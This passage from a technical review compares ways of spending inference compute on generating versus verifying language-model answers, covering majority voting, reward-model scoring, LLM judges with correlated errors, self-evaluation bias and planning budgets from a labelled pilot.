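In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 128 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Singhi and colleagues had fine-tuned a copy of the model to write critiques, using examples from GPT-4o, which saw the reference solutions. Critiques could be twice as long as solutions, so λ was 2. At equal compute, voting was better than checking over most of the range. Checking needed 8 times the compute to match the best that voting achieved, and 128 times to beat it by 3.8 points. Earlier work had compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions, which made checking look more efficient. With 32 critiques per solution, checking matched voting while using a quarter as many solutions, but a solution with 32 critiques takes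 65 times as much compute as a solution alone.

The other models tested showed the same pattern with different numbers. A "prompted" verifier is the unmodified model instructed to check candidates. GPQA-Diamond is a hard subset of the GPQA science questions, and AIME is a difficult American school mathematics contest.

| Solver and verifier | Problems | Compute to match voting's best | Gain over voting's best | Compute for that gain |
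|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8 points | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4 points | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7 points | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond | – | 2.5 points | 256× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5 points | 16× |

The gains rest on few problems. On MATH, 3.8 points is about five of 128 problems, and on GPQA-Diamond, 2.5 points is fewer than two of 64. The increase in compute is better established because it appears in every row. Voting stops improving at around 128 solutions in the main experiment, so even an inefficient verifier helps someone who has compute left over beyond that point.

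Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that, under certain conditions on the base model, training methods that learn from a verifier's signal outperform those that imitate worked solutions by a margin that grows with the length allowed for an answer. This gives some theoretical support for checking at large budgets, but the result concerns how to fine-tune a model and doesn't establish how to split compute when using one.

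### How the split changes as the budget grows

Singhi and colleagues also studied how to divide compute once a system uses the verifier. They sampled up to 128 solutions to each MATH problem and up to 128 critiques of each solution, found the best combination at each compute budget C, and fitted a curve to the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a system should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques of each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B.

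At large budgets the compute used is close to λSV, so the two exponents should add up to about 1. In the three fits they add up to 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12, which roughly indicates how exact the fits are. The best number of candidates grows faster than the number of checks, as in the running example, where going from 50 units to 400 raises the candidates sixfold and doubles the checks. For the same eightfold increase, the Llama-3.1-8B curve gives 3.3 times the solutions and 2.2 times the critiques.

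The exponents describe only growth, not the starting level, so they don't imply that most of the budget should go to solutions. In most cases Singhi and colleagues needed at least 32 critiques per solution for good results, because single critiques were so noisy. With λ at 2, 32 critiques per solution put 98% of the compute into checking.

They found that harder problems and better verifiers both favour verification. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, 32 critiques per solution raised the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting, though only at high budgets. Voting picks the most common answer, which is less likely to be right on hard problems. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier reached the same accuracy as the prompted one with up to 16 times less compute, even though its critiques could be twice as long.

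Results with newer models do not clearly differ. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on 100 GPQA questions to test a verifier that rewrites a solution as a chain of small steps, has language models judge each step, and then certifies the answer or declines to give one. Processing one question this way took about as much output text as eight attempts at solving it. The verifier certified an answer 35% of the time, and 87.6% of those answers were right. A vote among eight attempts, answering only the 35 questions with the most agreement, was right on 82.9%. With so few questions, the difference could be anywhere from 8 points in the vote's favour to 18 points in the verifier's. Thirty attempts used about 1.6 times the verifier's total text and did better than either, with 92.7% right on 41 questions.

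Part of the verifier's compute budget produced no judgements. In a diagnostic run on a similar system, 88 of 100 problems ran to completion, and 52 of those ended because the model failed to write the chain of steps in a valid form, so the chain never reached a judge. Anyone estimating the compute for this kind of verifier should count these failures separately from rejections, because a better judge would not prevent them.

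### Cheap scores and written critiques

A reward model (also called a scoring or discriminative verifier) scores a solution by reading it once, which is much quicker than writing a critique. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model and compared it with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes critiques. The solver was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model.

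Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took about 2 × 10^16 arithmetic operations. Scoring them added 2%, while a single Heimdall critique of each added about 155%. For the fixed plan, the ratio of verification compute to generation compute is therefore 0.02 with the scorer and 1.55 with Heimdall. On one graphics processor, generation took 24 minutes, scoring took 1.7 seconds, and two Heimdall critiques of each solution took 57 minutes.

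The low-compute scores were not good enough to use alone. Submitting the highest-scoring of 32 solutions gave lower accuracy than a plain vote on three of the four benchmarks. The gap widened with more solutions because larger samples were more likely to include a rare wrong answer with a very high score. Combining the scores with the vote worked better than using either alone.

| Method, with 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
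|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score, less a penalty for rare answers | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. The method in the last row takes an answer's average score and subtracts a penalty of α ln N/(n + 1), where n is how many of the N solutions gave that answer and α is set to 0.5. Suppose that among 32 solutions, one answer appears 12 times with an average score of 0.50, and another appears once with a score of 0.95. The penalties are 0.13 and 0.87, so the common answer wins by 0.37 to 0.08. An isolated high score can't win, but the choice between two fairly common answers can still depend on their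 scores.

At small and medium budgets these combined methods also beat Heimdall, even though it used the same penalty for rare answers. On AIME 2025, with two critiques per solution, Heimdall did better only above 2.2 × 10^16 operations or 22.5 minutes per problem. The low-compute scorer's largest lead, 15.3 points, came at 13.8 minutes. Much of that lead comes from Heimdall's running time on a single processor, where writing one long solution takes over four minutes and critiquing it twice takes nine more. Within 13.8 minutes Heimdall had only one or two solutions to choose from, while the scorer had sixteen. With two more minutes, Heimdall had about four and the lead fell to 2.8 points. When processors work in parallel, it is fairer to compare by operations, and the scorer led by 6.1 points at 5 × 10^15 operations and 2.5 points at 10^16.

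For problems with comparable answers, a scored vote is a good default at moderate budgets. In the table, it improves on the plain vote by 0.5 to 2.5 points for almost no money. A large pool of candidates may not be needed. *HSRM* (2026), which uses a language model's internal activations to score answers, reports only small gains beyond 16 candidates, apparently because the first 16 already included most of the correct answers that sampling could find.

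### Where there is nothing to vote on

Two correct programs or proofs rarely match line for line, so selecting a candidate requires some kind of check instead of a vote on answers. The budget question is then which kind of check to use.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that a model judges its own programs better in pairs than one at a time. When the model scores each program alone out of ten, it gives too many of them full marks. In one case, 12 of 16 candidates scored 10 but only four of the 16 were correct, and the method submitted a program that was too slow to pass. In the paired version, the model rates two programs together. A win counts for more when the ratings are far apart, and the method selects the candidate with the best weighted record.

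With a total of 64 model calls for generation and checking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks with paired checks and 33% with single checks. A paired check reads two programs, so counting calls slightly understates its compute, but the gap is large. On repairs to real software, Gemini 2.5 Flash with eight candidates scored 33.3% with paired checks, 28.3% with single checks and 26.3% when the first candidate was taken. The gains were again largest on hard problems. GPT-OSS-20B went from 40.2% with one attempt to 63.9% on the hard programming tasks, while it already solved 99.3% of the easy ones.

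The method also varies the number of checks per candidate. Each candidate first gets a minimum number of comparisons. The rest of the budget goes to pairs with nearly equal records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because the outcome of a lopsided match is easy to predict. With the same number of comparisons, this pairing scored 76.3% on one benchmark, compared with 72.5% for random pairing.

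For proofs, the design of the check seems to matter more than how often it is repeated. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares verifiers built on gpt-oss-120b, each set to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On one set of 108 solutions, a vote of 16 judgements caught 38% of the invalid ones. OSVerify, a verifier that divides the work between a proposer and a validator, caught 70%, and 90% once the validator had been trained for the task. The ratio t/f is about 1.5 for the vote of 16, 3.2 for the untrained OSVerify and 9 for the trained one, which matches the running example's verifier. OSVerify beat repeated voting at every matched token budget, and the trained version needed about a quarter of the compute for the same result, although training did not improve results on one of the three test sets.

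### When the verifier should solve the problem itself

A language model that can judge an answer can usually produce one too, so the compute used for each check could instead go toward having the verifier generate its own solution.

There is some evidence that checking solutions is easier than writing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, then compared the grades with human annotators' verdicts. Each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would grade correctly exactly as often as it wrote correctly, so the result shows some ability to find errors but doesn't show that the models find most of them.

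The advantage also disappears if the verifier writes a second solution instead of checking the candidate. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that another fluent solution can overturn a correct answer. It recommends asking the verifier for a concrete inconsistency between the candidate and the problem, such as an arithmetic slip or a violated condition, and keeping the candidate if the verifier finds none.

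The choice of verifier also matters. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran 37 models on nine benchmarks and calculated "verifier gain", the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy (here, the precision ceiling minus the base rate). Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier of a different family. The newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. For such a model, the compute used to generate a candidate already includes some checking.

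A strong verifier from another model family may improve the results by solving the question itself and ignoring the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates selecting from solving by running each verifier twice, once with the candidates and once without them. Qwen3.5-27B answered each multiple-choice question about a long video eight times, and a verifier then watched the video and chose among the answers. The table shows the results with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as the verifier.

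| Benchmark | Vote over 8 answers | Muse choosing among them | Muse answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes | 59.1% | 61.9% | 59.4% |
| MLVU-Test | 73.2% | 74.0% | 68.3% |
| TempCompass | 79.2% | 87.2% | 88.3% |
| VRBench | 91.0% | 87.8% | 84.1% |

On TempCompass, Muse did slightly better without seeing the candidates than when selecting among them, so generating eight answers brought no benefit, even though selection beat the vote by 8 points. On VRBench, the candidates helped Muse, but selection still did worse than the vote, which takes no verification compute. Selection clearly beat both alternatives only on Video-Holmes, and its lead over the vote there depends on how answers are scored. The study's main scoring counts a correct answer even when none of the candidates gave it. When only answers from the candidate pool counted, the lead was no longer statistically reliable.

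None of the verifiers tested, from the small Phi-3.5-V to GPT-5.6 Sol, beat the vote where the vote was already right more than about 87% of the time. That threshold is based on two sets of answers. Below it, only strong verifiers tended to beat the vote. Phi-3.5-V answered 32.5% of Video-Holmes questions correctly on its own and 51.8% when it could see the candidates, which was still 7 points below the vote. The number of correct answers the vote had missed poorly predicted whether a verifier would help.

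Anyone setting a compute budget can run the same comparison on a small labelled set before verifying at scale. Once the candidates exist, measuring the vote's accuracy takes no further model calls, and if it is already near 90% there is little reason to run the verifier. Otherwise, one run of the verifier with the candidates and one without are enough to compare all three options. The study measured accuracy but not the tokens or money each option used, so a choice between options with similar accuracy has to be based on a separate estimate of those.

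## When repeated checks make the same mistakes

The fixed plans above treat errors in repeated checks as independent, so a wrong candidate that has passed one check is no more likely than any other wrong candidate to pass the next. But real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. Some wrong candidates are convincing enough to pass every time, so repeating the check cannot remove them.

Suppose that half of the false acceptances in the running example come from such candidates. Then 5% of wrong candidates pass every check, and each of the other 95% passes any given check with a probability of about 5.3%, which accounts for the other half. Correct candidates still pass each check independently with a probability of 90%. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are correct.

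| Acceptances required | Correct candidates left | Wrong candidates left | Precision | Precision with independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 50 | 45% | 81% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 43% | 97% |

The first check discards 855 wrong candidates, but the second discards only 45 because half of the 95 wrong candidates that remain always pass. Passing the first check multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 9, while passing the second multiplies them by only 1.7. Nearly all the wrong candidates that reach the third check always pass, so it discards about four correct candidates and two wrong ones. Precision falls because 63% of the candidates it rejects are correct, a higher share than among those it keeps.

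Accepting any candidate that passes two checks out of three does better here, with a precision of 47%, because a correct candidate can still pass after one mistaken rejection. With independent checks, the same rule was much worse than requiring two unanimous acceptances. Taking the majority of more checks raises precision to at most 51%, the level reached when all 50 correct candidates pass along with the 47.5 wrong ones that always do. The figures also depend on whether the verifier repeats its mistaken rejections. If it rejected the same 10% of correct candidates every time, requiring two acceptances would give a precision of 47%, and requiring three would give 49%.

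Repeated errors change the best plan. With a budget of 400 units and independent checks, the best choice was 200 candidates with four checks each, which succeeded 99.6% of the time. When checks repeat the same mistakes, that plan succeeds 41% of the time. Two checks per candidate succeed 45% of the time, and 43% with a budget of only 50 units. The earlier advice to lean towards an extra check when unsure does not apply in this case.

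### When a majority vote lowers the ceiling

Iyengar models this dependence by giving each candidate its own acceptance probability, r. Repeated checks on one candidate are independent given r, but r varies between candidates and is close to 1 for a persuasive wrong answer. The true acceptance rate t is the average of r over correct candidates, and the false acceptance rate f is the average over wrong ones.

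Let T_k and F_k be the probabilities that a majority of k checks accepts a correct candidate and a wrong one, with k odd to avoid ties. For a single check, T_1 = t and F_1 = f. Putting T_k and F_k into the precision formula gives a ceiling of

pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)(F_k/T_k)).

For a given base rate, the ceiling therefore depends only on the ratio F_k/T_k. A majority of k checks lowers it, compared with one check, exactly when

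F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

which means that false acceptances grow by a larger factor than true ones.

A majority vote can increase false acceptances because it makes each candidate more likely to get its usual verdict. A wrong candidate with r = 75% passes a majority of three checks 84% of the time and a majority of very many checks almost always. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong candidates have r = 75% and the rest have r = 5%, so a single check accepts 47% of wrong candidates and a majority of very many checks accepts 60%. If the verifier always accepts 90% of correct candidates and always rejects the other 10%, voting doesn't change how many correct candidates are accepted. At a base rate of 40%, the ceiling therefore falls from 56% to 50%.

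A rise in false acceptances doesn't always lower the ceiling. If every correct candidate instead has r = 60%, a majority vote over many checks raises true acceptances from 60% to 100%. False acceptances grow by a smaller factor, from 47% to 60%, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

### Eight judges on mathematics and science

Iyengar tested the condition on recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges, which had assessed answers written by a large Llama model. For each call, Iyengar drew a judge at random.

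| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted, nine calls against one | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Change in correct answers accepted | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling, one call | 71.8% | 56.9% |
| Average ceiling, nine calls | 71.7% | 63.8% |
| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On the mathematics problems, false acceptances grew by the larger factor, and nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems. These losses were small and gains on other problems offset them, so the extra calls made no difference on average. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote accepts nearly all of those.

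On the science questions, the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and using nine calls raised the ceiling on success for 86% of the questions. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grew because more candidates brought success closer to the higher ceiling.

Those gains were measured at equal numbers of candidates, so they don't account for the compute that the extra calls use. Iyengar also compared plans at equal budgets, counting one verdict as one generation. On MATH-500, one verdict per candidate came within 0.1 points of the best plan, and nine verdicts fell 1.7 points short. On GPQA, one verdict fell 2.6 points short and nine fell 3.8 points short, so neither extreme suited the whole range of budgets.

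### Judges from different developers

The eight judges were already different models, but errors overlap even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

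A panel's overlap can be expressed as a number of effective votes. If the errors of n judges have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so adding similar judges can never take the panel past that limit.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6, and any five of the nine were worth about 2.0. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best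 single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on all three datasets of this kind. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the correct answers.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the overlap, because the panel was also equivalent to 2.0 independent votes when the task was to choose the better of two responses.

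Newer and more accurate judges share even more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The table shows their results on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models in which the judge picks the better response.

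| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the weak open-weight models to the six strong ones doubled the effective votes, because the two groups make mistakes on different pairs. Yet the three strongest judges alone were slightly more accurate than all eleven. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the strong models had less of an advantage and the mixed panel was the most accurate. Effective votes measure how little the judges duplicate one another, so a panel can have more of them than a smaller panel and still be less accurate.

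Models' errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

In the modified running example, the errors of two checks have a correlation of 0.45, within the range that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured. Adding a second judge from another company should therefore give an improvement closer to going from 32% to 45% than from 32% to 81%. The exact figure depends on which candidates the judges get wrong together, which an average correlation doesn't show.

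Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were to one another. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more of the generator's wrong answers it accepted.

### Where self-evaluation levels off

The resemblance is greatest when a model judges its own candidates. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated rating helps in that case. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each wrote 128 solutions to every problem in three sets, covering competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Each model then rated its own solutions over many rounds. In every round, a program put the solutions into new random groups of four, and the model rated the solutions in each group together. The solution with the highest average rating became the answer.

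To separate random errors from repeated ones, the study looks at every pair of one correct and one wrong solution. Let e be the probability that the wrong one gets an average rating at least as high as the correct one. Then

e = e² + e(1 − e).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A pair with e = 10% contributes 1 point of squared bias and 9 of variance, and a pair with e = 90% contributes 81 points of squared bias and 9 of variance. The average ratings vary less with more rounds. If the model tends to rate the correct solution higher, e falls towards zero and both terms disappear. If it tends to rate the wrong solution higher, e rises towards 100%, so the variance disappears but the squared bias grows.

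Accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage, which is the score a perfect selector would get. Between the 10th and 20th rounds, the variance fell by 19–28%, while the bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues extended a curve that closely fits the 20 rounds and estimate that bias's share would reach 91–99% with unlimited rounds.

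Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, had the same problem. When it chose among eight of its own attempts at each command-line task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, its accuracy levelled off 9 points below coverage. It compared summaries of the attempts, so some of the gap may come from details the summaries left out.

On one mathematics problem, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly missed an error when it rated a solution alone. The problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. Of the model's 128 solutions, 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. One of the 67 had assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. When the model rated this solution alone, it gave a score of 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts. When it rated the solution in random groups of four, it gave a score of 1 or 2 in 17 of 20. In one group that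 included a correct solution, the model compared the two different answers to determine which was possible and found the unjustified assumption.

### Improving the check instead of repeating it

In that example, asking the question differently worked where repeating it 20 times had not. Across the mathematics and puzzle sets, rating solutions in groups of four raised the best accuracy by 2 to 7 points over rating them one at a time or using the paired tournament of Singh and colleagues, whichever did better. On programming problems the three methods reached similar accuracy, and groups of eight increased the bias, possibly because the model had too much to compare at once.

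Replacing the judge can help more. When GPT-OSS-20B rated Qwen3.5-4B's solutions instead of Qwen3.5-4B rating its own, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. But GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, so the gain doesn't show that using a different judge is enough. Gemma-4-E4B provides a better test of that because its bias on programming was about the same as Qwen3.5-4B's. Only Qwen3.5-4B put the correct solution first on 6.2% of the pairs, and only Gemma did on 7.7%. Combining the two could therefore beat either judge alone, but by much less than combining two independent judges could.

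In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how they used a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and measured how often it rated a successful attempt at a Terminal-Bench task above a failed one.

The first change was to use finer scores. A judge that returned a single whole number gave tied scores in 26.7% of comparisons. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one, so the method averages the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities. This removed the ties, and going from the coarsest setting to 20 score levels raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. One reading with the finer scores was about as accurate as the average of 16 readings with whole-number scores.

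For one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, the whole-number judge put the correct attempt first in 12 of 100 runs and tied in the other 88. If coin flips had settled the ties, it would have been right about 56 times. The judge with 20 averaged levels was right 77 times. The judge's written reasoning had already identified the fault in the failed attempt, but so mildly that the whole-number score usually didn't change.

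The second change replaced one general question about correctness with three narrower ones: whether the attempt met every requirement, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of signs of failure. Each question alone gave 75.2–76.4% accuracy, and the three together gave 78.3%. Repeating the same finely scored check 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Most of that gain came from the early repetitions, and Kwok and colleagues attribute the slowdown to biases that the repetitions share on harder examples.

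Even with these improvements, the judge fell well short of a perfect selector. Choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench V2 task, it raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the judge achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

### A different kind of evidence

A language-model judge reads a program and decides whether it looks right, while a test runs it, so their errors have different causes. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) measured what a test adds to a panel of seven such judges. The panel voted on 3,241 programs and classified 82.4% of them correctly. This is a weak result, because accepting every program would have been right 80.4% of the time.

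Shu then replaced one judge's vote, chosen at random, with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Accuracy rose to 84.3%, or to 85.6% when the replaced vote always came from the majority side. All of the gain came from the 16% of programs on which the panel had split 4 to 3, because replacing one vote can change the result only when the split is that close. The other programs accounted for 370 of the panel's 569 errors, which the test result could not correct.

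The partial tests alone classified 87.6% of the programs correctly, more than any version of the panel. When the judges make the same errors and the test is more reliable, letting the test decide makes more sense than giving it one vote in seven. The size of the advantage may not carry over to other checks. The partial tests were a subset of the full tests that defined a correct program, so they could miss a fault but never reject a correct program.

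### How to tell that another check is worthless

The most direct way to judge an extra check is to try it on labelled candidates that have already passed the existing checks. The share of correct candidates it accepts, divided by the share of wrong ones it accepts, is the factor by which its acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that no strategy can use a verifier with a ratio of 1 to raise reliability above the generator's base rate.

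In the modified running example, the ratio is 9 for the first check, 1.7 for the second and 0.94 for the third. Someone who measured the verifier only on fresh candidates would find a ratio of 9 and expect the same from every later check. The test needs few labels, because only about 90 of 1,000 candidates pass the first two checks. A sample of that size is too small to distinguish 0.94 from 1, but it can easily distinguish either from 9. A ratio somewhat above 1 shows that the check is informative, but whoever sets the budget still has to compare the compute it uses with the compute needed for more candidates or a different check.

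The ratio test suits a rule that requires every check to accept. For a majority vote, the equivalent is to compare the growth in false and true acceptances, as Iyengar did. An extra check can sometimes be ruled out without labels. If it repeats the earlier verdict on every candidate, or if a panel's votes are never close enough for one more judge to change the result, it adds nothing, however accurate it is. If verdicts do change, labels are needed to determine whether the changes are improvements or noise.

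An average correlation is a less reliable guide. In Shu's experiment, replacing a judge with the tests improved accuracy but barely changed the number of effective votes, which went from 2.61 to 2.57. Hossain and colleagues produced the opposite failure by relabelling a fifth of their examples, choosing ones where judges with a shared weakness had swayed the vote. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, which made the panel appear more independent. Yet even on examples where at least three-quarters of the judges agreed, the majority was now wrong about a fifth of the time.

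## Measuring the error rates and choosing a plan from a small labelled trial

The calculations so far took p, t and f as known. In practice someone has to estimate them, usually from a labelled pilot. A pilot also shows how much tasks differ in difficulty and how far repeated checks repeat their mistakes, which is enough to compare plans before paying for one. The work goes in this order:

1. Sample tasks at random from the work the system will do.
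2. Draw several candidates for each task from every generator under consideration.
3. Label all of them as right or wrong, including those the verifier rejects, because estimates of p and t need both.
4. Run the verifier on every candidate, several times if a plan might repeat checks, and record each verdict, score and cost.
5. On half of the tasks, fit the rates and how they vary from task to task.
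6. Predict the success of every plan the budget covers.
7. Choose the plan with the highest prediction.
8. Replay the stored candidates of the other half under that plan, and under a simple alternative such as using no verifier.

In the running example, 50 tasks with 16 candidates each give 800 candidates, about 40 correct and 760 wrong. Generating them and checking each once takes 1,000 units of compute. If an expert has to grade them, the labels will cost far more than the compute.

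### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The average solve rate poorly predicts how many problems a model will solve with more candidates. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten candidates per problem would solve 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%, of them. The solve rates measured for each problem put the figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

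A planner therefore needs the spread of solve rates, but a pilot measures each task's rate only roughly. A task with a true solve rate of 10% produces no correct candidate in eight draws 43% of the time, so a task with no correct candidates in the pilot may still be solvable. The beta-binomial model allows for this by assuming that each task has its own fixed solve rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β). The tasks are all about equally hard when α + β is large, and most have solve rates near 0 or 1 when it is small.

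Under this model, a first candidate is wrong with probability β/(α + β). If the first j candidates for a task are all wrong, the next is wrong with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j), which rises with j because each wrong candidate is evidence that the task is hard. The chance that all N candidates are wrong is the product of these probabilities for j from 0 to N − 1, and coverage is one minus that chance.

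With α = 0.33 and β = 0.88, the average solve rate is 27%. The chance that the next candidate is correct falls to 15% after one failure and 3% after nine. Coverage at ten candidates is 61%, as in the MATH data. About 35% of tasks in this distribution have solve rates below 5%, close to the 44 in 128 (34%) that Iyengar found. For a single task with no correct candidates in eight, the model gives an estimated solve rate of 3.6% instead of zero.

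Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Coverage at large N depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, so their method gives each new draw to the hardest task with the fewest attempts so far. They also derive an ideal allocation for a simpler estimator, which peaks at tasks with a solve rate of 1/(2N), or 5% when planning for ten candidates and 0.5% for a hundred. Estimating the verifier's overall error rates from a pilot that samples hard tasks more heavily requires undoing that weighting.

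The beta distribution is weak for the hardest tasks because it doesn't allow for impossible ones. In Iyengar's data, 26 of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified were not solved by any of the 175 agent systems. When Iyengar treated those systems as repeated attempts, coverage forecasts from a beta distribution were off by 3.8 points on average, compared with 2.2 for a model that allowed some tasks to have a success rate of exactly zero.

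### Verifier accuracy that changes with the task

The verifier's error rates also vary from task to task. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems into four groups by difficulty and found that language-model verifiers accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no steady trend. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems 39% of their mistaken rejections contained an error in the verifier's own solution. In Iyengar's data, the verifier of software repairs was more lenient on easy issues.

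Suppose again that the generator gets 10% of candidates right on half the tasks and none on the other half, and that t is 90% throughout. If the verifier accepts 18% of wrong candidates on the solvable tasks and 2% on the others, the precision ceiling averages 18%. If those two rates are swapped, it averages 42%. In both cases the pooled p is 5% and the pooled f is about 10%, so a planner can't tell from the pooled figures which case applies.

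The effect is large in real data too. On GPQA with 64 candidates, the forecast from pooled judge rates was that nine judge calls instead of one would add 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Iyengar's best method forecast a gain of 4.6. It keeps each pilot task's candidates together with their verdicts and averages the predicted success over tasks.

### SPLIT against fixed rules

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, automates the fitting and choosing in steps 5 to 7. It predicts success with the formula for S, extended to cover tasks of varying difficulty, generators that fail on the same tasks, and errors that recur when a check is repeated. The tests used stored outputs from 26 models and 175 agent systems on seven benchmarks. Most of the verifiers were real, including test suites, language-model judges and reward models. One was simulated, using the same compute per check as the running example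 and, on average, having the same error rates.

In the allocation tests, SPLIT chose a plan for each budget using a random half of the tasks, usually with 32 candidates per task. Iyengar then scored each plan on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, the chosen plan fell short of the best plan for that other half. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

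| Method | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent errors | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| Growth rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 11.95 | 0.78 | – |
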